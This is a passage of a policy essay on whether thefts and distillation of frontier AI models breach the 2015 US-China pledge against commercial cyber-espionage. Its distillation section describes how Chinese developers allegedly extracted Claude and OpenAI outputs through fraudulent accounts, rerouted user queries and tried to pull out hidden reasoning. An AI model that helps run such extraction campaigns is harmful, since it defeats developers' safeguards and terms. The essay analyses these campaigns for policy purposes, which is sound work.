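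The requests do show that the army wants commercial language models for military uses. McFaul and Bresnick report that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and other models to carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system for translation, question answering and analysis of flight paths. A research laboratory asked for 16 export-controlled Nvidia chips to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

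But DeepSeek was not necessarily the seller. Private companies that build DeepSeek's models into other products won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker whose machines mostly use Huawei's processors. Likewise, Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the army was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work. It based this judgement on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a system. That claim concerns the contractor's sales, not DeepSeek's, and may be unreliable because the contractor had a product to advertise.

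Some of the Chinese army's own researchers praise DeepSeek for needing less computing power, while others warn of unreliable tests, leaked data and overly aggressive choices of targets. A stolen American model that performed better could therefore interest the army, even though it can already use DeepSeek for free. But the army would then have to trust that the American developer had not hidden something in the model.

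iFlytek's case is different because the supplier itself has close links to the AI developer. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other company in the study by McFaul and colleagues that did not report state ownership. They included a speech-processing and translation system and software to support decisions. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the company in 2021, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. If a stolen model reached iFlytek, it would have an obvious route to the army.

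### How far does military-civil fusion work?

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and defence economies since the late 1970s. Deng Xiaoping began by encouraging military manufacturers to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. Under this policy, technology is also supposed to flow from civilian companies to the army. The government has made it easier for these companies to bid for military contracts, partly because it wants more competition among defence suppliers. Officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, but their goals don't seem to have changed.

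The procurement records are some evidence against complete fusion, under which the army could take any company's technology and a model stolen for a company would automatically be a model stolen for the army. An army with free use of civilian technology would not need to advertise thousands of contracts and choose among bidders. It might still pay for installation and support, though, and it could make other demands in secret.

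McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two AI contracts from the army. They called 243 of them "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that did not report state ownership.

| | State-owned companies | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | Fewer than the vendors | 764 | 423 |
| Total value, where known | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
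| Average value, where known | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |

Private companies have a real share of the army's AI business, but mostly through small contracts. Eleven of the 15 biggest contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. State-owned companies also remain sheltered from competition for major weapons contracts. Sichuan Tengden, which sold a combat drone to the army's Rocket Force, is a rare exception, though it had provincial government investors and a founder from a state aircraft institute.

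The label "nontraditional vendor" may exaggerate the change, because it depends on what companies say about themselves. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of these vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They also do not know whether private companies won contracts because of fusion policy or because they had better technology. Their data ends in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous, so it is a poor guide to how the army buys language models now.

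The evidence suggests that fusion gives the army more ways to buy from private companies, and that AI companies have good reasons to sell to it. But fusion does not make every AI company a military supplier, and investigators can learn almost nothing from it about a particular theft.

### What a military tie adds to the evidence of purpose

Suppose a Chinese intelligence service steals a model and gives it to Alibaba. The service might want Alibaba to adapt the model for the army, or it might want Alibaba's cloud business to beat Amazon's. Alibaba would be a sensible choice either way, because it has the engineers, the chips and the customers.

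The value of a tie as evidence depends on how often each kind of thief would choose a company that has one. In an invented example, officials with a military aim would choose a company on a US blacklist 90% of the time, and officials with a commercial aim would do so 70% of the time, because so many of China's strongest AI companies are blacklisted. An investigator who initially thought the two aims equally likely, and then learned that the recipient was on a blacklist, should raise the probability of a military aim only from 50% to about 56%. If officials with a commercial aim chose such companies only 10% of the time, the probability of a military aim would rise to 90%.

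The first pair of numbers is probably closer to the truth for large AI companies. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on the Pentagon's list, and officials who wanted to strengthen Chinese AI could hardly avoid working with them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026) describes how the list has steadily expanded and now includes companies in online shopping and solar power. As the list grows, being on it becomes weaker evidence of what a company would do with a stolen model.

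The ties matter much more to a different question, whether the army would eventually get the model. A company with army customers already knows what they need and how to deliver it, whatever the officials' aim. Under the National Intelligence Law, even a company without such customers might have to hand the model over on request.

If Moonshot received a stolen model and published the weights of a version of it, the Chinese army could download that version despite having no known relationship with Moonshot. So could any foreign competitor or army. Officials who wanted a secret military advantage would try to prevent publication, so their failure to object would be some evidence against a military aim.

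### A state-owned bank or carmaker as the recipient

Suppose the service gives the model to a large state-owned bank. The bank could use it to answer customers, detect fraud and assess loans more cheaply than its rivals. Officials who mainly wanted to develop cyber weapons or analyse satellite images would have little reason to choose a bank. The 2015 pledge covers state-owned companies too, so the theft would still be commercial. Although the bank has a closer ownership tie to the state than DeepSeek does, giving it the model would be better evidence of a commercial aim.

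A state-owned carmaker is a slightly harder case. It would probably use the model to design cars, run factories and improve its in-car voice assistants, all of which would help it sell more cars. But some Chinese carmakers also have military customers. Dongfeng, for example, builds off-road vehicles for the army as well as family cars. Commercial use would still dominate if the model went to Dongfeng's passenger-car division, but a security aim would be much easier to believe if it went to the engineers who work on military vehicles.

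A blacklist cannot replace this kind of detail. BYD, a private company and China's leading maker of electric cars, has been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since June 2026. An agency that stole a model so that BYD could sell better cars in Europe would still break the pledge.

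## Is copying a model through its public interface commercial espionage?

Copying a frontier model through its public interface, by distillation, usually has a commercial purpose, but it probably isn't commercial espionage under the 2015 pledge. In 2026 American developers and agencies accused several Chinese AI companies of copying models this way on a huge scale. The accusers have published little evidence that Chinese officials helped, and American law may not treat the copying as theft at all.

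### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

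Besides providing answers, the stronger model can write out its reasoning step by step, grade the weaker model's work, or create tasks for training the weaker model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude in all three ways.

Distillation transfers much less than a theft of weights. The weaker model picks up only the abilities that the questions draw out, and its developer needs a capable model to start with. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mostly helps with post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. It does not replace pretraining, which builds the basic abilities and takes far more computing power. Someone who steals the weights gets the results of both stages, even if the model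 is unreleased.

On the other hand, a distiller can move on to each new model, while someone who steals weights has only the version they stole. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### The accusations of 2026

The main accusations came from two American developers and the US government:

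- In February OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, as The Next Web reports. It did so in a letter to Congress.
- On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.
- On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS (2026). His memo promised to share intelligence with American developers.
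- In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.
- On 8 September three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024.
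- On 10 September Anthropic published new figures. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 12 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the total at nearly 200 million.

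These counts are a poor measure of how much each company learned. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges to MiniMax's 13 million, but the Shanghai researchers worked with only about 5,000 answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot also used some exchanges to serve its customers, passing their questions to Claude, presenting the answers as those of its own Kimi model and then training on them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

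### China's replies and the American response

China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations in the spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that Mao did not address the allegations against any particular company. She could have denied them in detail, since the agencies had named companies and models, but the lack of a specific denial doesn't confirm them.

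Chinese officials were a little more forthcoming in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

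That same month, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation. That statement leaves open whether Moonshot had ever trained on Claude's answers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft".

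By mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, though Zhipu was already listed for other reasons, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). No sanctions for distillation appear to have followed by early December. The October sanctions on Linwei Ding's company and four investment entities concerned Google's trade secrets. China's commerce ministry responded a week later with draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

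### How reliable is the September advisory?

The three agencies published little evidence that outsiders could check, but other sources support some of their allegations. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which suggests that Z.AI had been relying on distillation.

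Anthropic's figures fit the advisory too, but they may not be independent evidence, because the agencies could have got their information from Anthropic. The company also competes with the developers it accuses, and it supports the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines.

The advisory contains at least one error about DeepSeek. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. At least eight of the 12 came out later:

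| American model on the list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The agencies may have meant the whole R1 and V3 families, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 for the rest of the year. Even if they did, DeepSeek could not have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The agencies do not appear to have issued a correction.

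The mistake looks more like careless drafting than fabrication, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time and OpenAI complained about DeepSeek soon after R1's launch, as the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* notes. But we can't tell from the list what went into the original R1.

The claims about Moonshot also vary in strength. The agencies say that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Moonshot had little time to do this, because the June export controls meant that Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days before July. However, MiniMax's alleged switch within a day suggests that a prepared company could act fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, which is at least consistent with the claim. The agencies'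 list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, but training on that model's answers is hardly an attack, because OpenAI lets anyone download its weights under a permissive licence.

The agencies probably overstate distillation's role when they call it the "core" of these companies' development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor among several, including engineering and model design. Chan's distinction between the two stages of training supports that account.

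### Companies as takers, products as the purpose

These campaigns fit the pledge's phrase "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" better than almost any earlier case that American officials linked to the Chinese state. In the 2014 indictment, prosecutors had to connect army hackers to the companies they allegedly helped, but here the accused are themselves companies with products to sell, whatever their ties to the state. Anthropic says the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans. According to the agencies, DeepSeek sought help with legal tasks and creative writing, and Alibaba with customer-service dialogue.

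Two details make it harder to call this copying purely commercial. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. That serves the Communist Party, but a company also needs a compliant chatbot to do business in China. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed Claude a question from a Kimi user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. The user asked whether a person tracked by cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. This suggests that the army uses Kimi, but not that Moonshot copied Claude for the army.

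American officials nevertheless describe the campaigns as a security threat. Kratsios's memo covered both commercial and security harms. According to ASIS International, he warned that foreign companies could undercut American ones with products that match theirs on selected tests, and could strip out security protocols. Anthropic argues that copies without safeguards could help people develop biological weapons, and that Chinese developers could pass the copied abilities to the army and intelligence services. Neither these fears nor the June export controls are evidence that Moonshot or MiniMax wanted anything except a better product.

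The pledge leaves some doubt about whose intent matters, because "with the intent" could describe either the government's support or the theft itself. If it describes the theft, the companies' own plans are enough to establish intent. If it describes the support, investigators would have to show that officials wanted to help industry, which would not be difficult for a government that openly promotes its AI companies. China is therefore unlikely to avoid a charge of breaking the pledge by disputing intent.

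### Is it theft to break the terms of use?

The agencies' clearest legal complaint is that the companies violated American developers' terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. But violating those terms is a breach of contract, which is not the same as theft.

To call distillation theft under American trade-secret law, a developer would have to identify a secret and show that the copier acquired it by improper means. These include misrepresentation, which would help Anthropic if it could prove that the accounts were fraudulent. But they exclude reverse engineering, and questioning a product to learn how to build a similar one looks a lot like reverse engineering. Claude's ordinary answers are also hard to call secret, since Anthropic sells them to its customers.

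The developers' best precedent is a case about life insurance quotes. Compulife ran a website that gave quotes from its database, and a hacker working for a competitor collected more than 43 million of them in four days. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single one. Anthropic could argue the same about 151 million exchanges with Claude. However, Claude's answers are not pieces of its weights in the way that the quotes were pieces of Compulife's secret database.

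A model's hidden reasoning is much closer to the "confidential business information" in the pledge, because developers deliberately withhold it and often show customers only a summary of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract this reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

American officials have been careful about using the word "theft" when they discuss consequences. Bessent threatened only companies that cross the line into theft, and the officials in Chengdu said that some activities might cross it. Reuters states flatly that distillation is not illegal. That is true of the technique, but a company that opened accounts under false identities might still have committed fraud, which the pledge does not mention.

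"Cyber-enabled" causes less trouble. The copying happens entirely over a network, although nobody has to break into the developer's computers.

### What would count as "knowingly support"?

For a government to "knowingly support" a theft, its officials must know about it and help. The three agencies allege only that officials likely knew, which would not amount to support even if it were certain. They write "likely with Chinese government awareness" in their summary and use a similar phrase when they attribute the campaigns, but they don't explain in either place how they know. "Likely" in American intelligence reports usually means a probability of 55% to 80%.

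| Role of Chinese officials | Does it amount to knowing support? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They know about a campaign and do nothing | Probably not | The agencies' "likely" awareness; the July meeting in Chengdu |
| They promote distillation in general | No, unless they know they are helping companies to steal | A January policy on AI in manufacturing |
| They give a company money or chips for a campaign, knowing what it plans | Yes, if the copying is theft | None |
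| They order a campaign | Yes, and they would arguably be conducting it too | None |

Eight Chinese agencies issued the January policy, which encourages manufacturers to use distillation to make AI cheaper. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models. A factory could follow the policy by distilling one of DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public.

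Reuters also reports that Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers. If so, the ministry knows about the practice, but companies acting on its orders would have had less reason to ask what was allowed.

The pledge's wording also suggests that tolerating a thief is different from supporting him. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly *allow* others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights, but the pledge's drafters wrote "support." The same White House fact sheet contains a separate promise to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes and to curb malicious cyber activity from each country's territory. That promise would have been largely unnecessary if failing to stop a private thief already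 counted as support.

### Should the pledge cover copying that a government tolerates?

Critics of China can reply that this reading makes the pledge easy to evade. Chinese regulators review chatbots before companies offer them to the public, so they could demand an end to unauthorised distillation. If they don't, Chinese industry gets much of the advantage that the pledge was meant to prevent, without any official having to send a message that would prove state involvement. Beijing also cannot claim ignorance, because it was told about the problem at the meeting in Chengdu.

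This is a good argument for a stricter agreement, but the existing one does not go that far. Obama accepted in 2015 that Xi could not answer for every private thief. China has more control over a few large AI developers than over all its citizens, but its regulators have heard accusations, not proof. They could also reasonably ask why they should punish a company for breaking an American developer's terms of use when the United States has not shown that this is theft.

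On the public evidence, the campaigns belong in the private commercial square of the grid, if they are theft at all. New evidence could change that classification. The American chip rule of November 2026 threatens to cut Moonshot off from the foreign data centres where it trains its models. Suppose American officials showed a Chinese ministry proof that Moonshot was running a campaign to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, and the ministry then replaced the lost computing power, knowing that Moonshot would use it to continue. It would be hard to describe the ministry as merely aware of the campaign.

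## Do defence contracts make AI companies fair targets for foreign spies?

A defence contract gives foreign spies a legitimate reason to target an AI company, at least by the standard the United States applies to its own spying. American agencies may steal a foreign company's secrets to protect national security, but not to help American companies compete. A Chinese agency that followed the same rule could copy a model to study what the US military uses, but could not pass the copy to Alibaba to improve its products.

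A "fair" target here is one that governments expect each other to spy on, although the spying is still a crime in the victim's country. According to The Diplomat (2015), the United States uses its police and security agencies to stop China's national security spying, but would not normally ask China through diplomats to end it.

### The American rule on stealing trade secrets

The American rule has taken three main forms since 2013, none of them an act of Congress.

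| Text | Methods covered | What it rules out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by James Clapper, director of national intelligence, 2013 | All foreign intelligence capabilities | Stealing trade secrets for US companies, or giving them intelligence, to make them more competitive or profitable | A public description of practice, not a law |
| Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), 2014 | Signals intelligence | Collecting trade secrets to give US companies or sectors a competitive advantage | President Biden revoked this part in 2022 |
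| Executive Order 14086, 2022 | Signals intelligence | The same | Apparently in force |

Under a footnote to PPD-28, the White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), certain economic purposes did not count as seeking a competitive advantage. These included finding out whether a company was breaking trade rules or sanctions, or whether a government was directing it. An agency could therefore read a foreign steelmaker's files for evidence of illegal subsidies, even though American steelmakers would benefit if the evidence led to tariffs. The footnote introduced its examples with "such as", which left room for other economic purposes.

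That footnote is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) revoked all of PPD-28 except two sections and a classified annex. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), issued the same day, repeats the ban in nearly the same words but without the footnote. President Trump left this order in place when he revoked dozens of President Biden's other orders on his first day back in office. In September 2025 the EU's General Court relied on the order's safeguards when it upheld an agreement on sending personal data to the United States.

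The order allows agencies to collect trade secrets "only" to protect national security, which on its face excludes a theft partly meant to help companies. The United States therefore seems to hold itself to something close to the any-purpose rule for mixed motives. The order also adopts an existing definition of national security that covers national defence and foreign relations. A Chinese agency that relied on the American rule would have to give up China's broader definition, which includes economic development.

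But the order has gaps. It covers only signals intelligence, so it does not apply to an agent who bribes an employee. It may not cover copying model weights either, because its scope follows that of PPD-28, which generally applied to collecting communications and information about communications. Weights stored on a developer's server are arguably neither. The president can also add new objectives for spying, and can keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

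Clapper's statement is broader than the 2015 pledge because it covers every method of spying and also rules out giving companies intelligence that an agency already has.

But Clapper chose his words carefully, as the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith points out in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* (2015). Clapper ruled out sharing secrets with American companies to make them more competitive or profitable, but he didn't rule out sharing them for other reasons. His wording would allow an agency to steal a Chinese model and give it to an American defence contractor to build a weapon.

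### Huawei and Petrobras

The best evidence of how the United States applies its rule comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013. They describe spying on Huawei and on Petrobras, Brazil's state-run oil company.

The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in March 2014 that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network. Goldsmith (2014) summarises their findings in *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration*. The agency copied an email archive and the secret source code of some products, and from January 2009 it could read much of the company's email, including the chief executive's. It wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese army and to prepare for operations in other countries. According to an NSA document, many of the agency's targets communicated over Huawei products, so it wanted to know how to exploit those products.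 The agency also feared that Huawei's equipment would help China intercept communications.

The Huawei source code that the NSA copied is a close precedent for model weights. It belonged to products that ordinary telecoms companies bought, and Huawei's competitors would have liked to see it. The American justification therefore depended on what the NSA did with the code. A Chinese agency that copied Claude's weights could offer the same justification by saying that it wanted to find weaknesses in American systems that run on them.

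One of the NSA's aims was to find out whether Huawei was working for the Chinese army, so it did not need proof of this beforehand. The leaked documents did not show whether the NSA had found evidence for its fear about interception.

Petrobras had a weaker connection to security. Brazil's TV Globo reported in September 2013 that the NSA was spying on the company, but did not establish what the agency was collecting, according to emptywheel's *James Clapper's Financial War on the World*. Globo's sources suggested that the NSA might want deep-sea drilling technology, or geological data valuable in auctions for drilling rights. Marcy Wheeler, who runs emptywheel, thought the agency might only be trying to forecast the oil market.

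In his statement responding to the Globo report, Clapper argued that economic intelligence could give early warning of financial crises and explain other countries' economic policies. The Intercept (2014) argues that such reports forced the United States to stop denying economic spying and instead admit it, while insisting that American companies never benefited.

The American rule would have allowed the NSA to use Petrobras's geological data to predict the world's oil supply, but not to help an American company bid in an auction. Globo's report offered no proof that any company had received the data, but outsiders had to trust the NSA not to share it. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2014) on the Huawei reports warned that spying for national security can drift into economic espionage.

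These cases suggest that an American agency doesn't need to find a defence contract before it spies on a company, though a contract makes the security motive easier to explain.

### Does the American rule only serve American interests?

Goldsmith's main criticism is that the United States chose a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable espionage that suited its own interests. In *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle* (2014), he argues that a country with a great deal of intellectual property and a huge capacity for spying would naturally want to permit most espionage but forbid theft to benefit companies. He thought China's position at the time was more or less the opposite.

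Goldsmith uses the aircraft makers Airbus and Boeing to show how much the rule permits. American officials told the New York Times that the NSA could not spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing, but could spy on European trade negotiators to help American ones. Goldsmith adds that the NSA could also spy on Airbus to prepare for trade talks. Boeing might benefit from those talks without ever seeing a stolen document. He also cites a 1990s NSA estimate that its signals intelligence had been worth tens of billions of dollars to American industry over several years.

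Former CIA director James Woolsey acknowledged in 2000 that the United States targeted foreign companies over sanctions, bribery and dual-use technologies. This last category would include frontier models. Woolsey added that American companies mostly had no need to steal foreign technology, and Goldsmith gives the same reason why the United States gives up so little by forbidding such theft.

Goldsmith called American complaints hypocritical in March 2014, but by May he doubted that it was the right word, because a government that keeps to its own narrow rule is not a hypocrite. He does not object to a government seeking a rule that suits it, but he wanted a justification that would persuade other countries. He predicted in Lawfare that the American one, an "obviously self-serving argument", would convince nobody outside the United States.

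China and the other G20 members accepted almost the same rule in 2015, so his prediction was at least partly wrong. But they may not have been convinced, and China was facing American sanctions at the time.

A better reply is that the rule can benefit other countries even if the United States designed it for itself. Governments have their own intelligence services and expect others to spy on them, while few companies can defend themselves against a foreign state. Forbidding states to steal for the benefit of their companies protects businesses everywhere that invest in research, while still letting governments spy on one another's armies. China also has more to lose than it did in 2014, because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have training methods and unreleased models that American competitors might want.

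But this reply works only if the security exception applies to every country. The United States can't reasonably claim it for its own theft of Huawei's source code and deny it to China whenever the victim is American.

### What AI companies do for the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the contracts were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of advanced AI for national security. Anthropic had announced in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks.

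American military and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that the military also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. If these reports are right, Claude was part of the military's equipment, and any foreign army would want to understand it.

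On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Courts have ruled differently on the two labels. In August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and cost lives. Hegseth did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

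The surviving label keeps all of Anthropic's products out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other developers had taken Anthropic's place. By May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreements covering classified systems.

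Anthropic's position could still change. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials whose brief mentions the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the Trump administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to rehear the case.

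### Would Washington spy on a Chinese AI company with army contracts?

The United States would almost certainly consider a Chinese AI developer with army contracts a proper target. Biden's 2022 order lists 12 legitimate objectives for signals intelligence, and at least four could apply.

| Objective in the 2022 order | How a Chinese AI developer could fit |
|---|---|
| Protecting against foreign military capabilities | The Chinese army uses its models |
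| Understanding an entity that acts for a foreign military or that a foreign military controls | The army directs some of its work |
| Protecting against cyber threats that a foreign organisation creates or exploits | Its models can find and exploit software flaws |
| Improving American agencies' own ability to spy or operate, in support of another objective | Its models would help American analysts or hackers |

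iFlytek Digital, which won 20 army contracts in two years, would be an easy case. DeepSeek is less clear because outsiders don't know how closely it works with the army, but the Huawei operation suggests that the NSA could target it to find out.

By the same reasoning, China could treat Google, OpenAI and xAI as fair targets. Their models could become part of the US military's capabilities, and a Chinese agency would want to know how good the models are and how they fail.

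An American AI company that supplies the military is an obvious target for a foreign army that wants to know what capabilities it could face, despite two objections American officials could raise. The first is that American companies are free to turn the military down, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons. But the models of companies that do sign contracts are no less useful to the Pentagon because of that freedom. The second is that China has no public rule against stealing for companies, so it shouldn't benefit from the half of the American doctrine that permits spying for security. This is a good reason to distrust China's account of a particular theft, but it doesn't make a military supplier a less obvious target.

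The two countries' options differ somewhat, though. The 2022 order requires American agencies to prefer less intrusive sources when these are available and suitable. The NSA can download DeepSeek's published weights, so it would have reason to steal only what DeepSeek keeps private. A Chinese agency can buy access to Claude or get it by hiding its identity, but it cannot download the weights, which it might need to study the model closely.

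Anthropic's exclusion from military work weakens one argument for spying on it. If a contract were the only test, Anthropic would have become a less legitimate target after the Pentagon cut it off, and could become a legitimate one again if it won its case. But the last two objectives in the table do not depend on contracts. A Chinese agency could argue that Mythos threatens Chinese networks or would help the agency's own hackers. If the NSA may steal a model because it would be useful for spying, a company cannot avoid being a target just by refusing military work.

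### What a contract can and cannot justify

A defence contract explains the theft of some secrets much better than others.

| What the spies take | Does a defence contract explain it? |
|---|---|
| A version of the model retrained for the military | Yes |
| Results of tests on military tasks | Yes |
| Weights that a consumer product also uses | Yes, if the military uses them too, though a company would also want them |
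| Training methods for future models | Partly, because they could help predict what the military will have next |
| Private customers and prices | No |

The 2022 order requires collection to be "as tailored as feasible", so an American agency could not cite one military contract to justify copying everything a company owns. If Chinese hackers took Google's cloud prices along with a model built for the Pentagon, China would need a reason other than the Pentagon's use of the model to justify taking the prices.

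The contract also does little to settle who may receive the stolen material. Suppose a Chinese agency steals a model that xAI supplies to the Pentagon and gives it to Alibaba. If Alibaba only tests the model for weaknesses and reports to the army, the agency has a plausible security purpose. But if the agency stole it to help Alibaba improve its own Qwen models, China has broken the pledge, even though xAI is a military supplier.

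The first arrangement can easily turn into the second. Alibaba's engineers cannot forget what they learn from the model, and the company has a strong incentive to use it in products. An agency that wanted to keep the two separate could hold the weights on its own computers and let approved engineers work on them there. If it sent Alibaba an unrestricted copy, its claim to have only a military purpose would be harder to believe.

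### Can spies take only the military part of a model?

Defence contracts usually do not make AI companies fair targets for foreign spies, because a model has no separate set of weights for military work. If the Pentagon and the public use the same weights, a spy cannot copy only the part used for defence.

A separate military version would help only a little in distinguishing security espionage from commercial espionage. Developers can retrain a model for a particular customer and save the result as a new set of weights. A spy could then steal only the military set, but it would retain most of the original model's capabilities, so a company could still use it to build a chatbot. Developers can instead save the changes as an adapter, a small file that alters how the original model behaves. An adapter is useless without the original weights, so a spy who wanted the military system would need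 both.

ClaudeGov, Anthropic's version of Claude for government, raises this problem in practice. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after delivering it. But the judges still considered it a risk that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. They were considering reliability, not espionage, but a foreign spy could also conclude that Anthropic's connection to the model matters. Studying Anthropic's training could help explain how ClaudeGov behaves, even if its weights differ from those of the public Claude.

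Nobody can divide a model's weights into defence and commercial parts, so the only practical limit is on how the thief uses them. The United States cited the same kind of limit to defend taking Huawei's source code. In both cases, the victim cannot check whether the thief keeps to it.

### Can a small contract expose a whole company?

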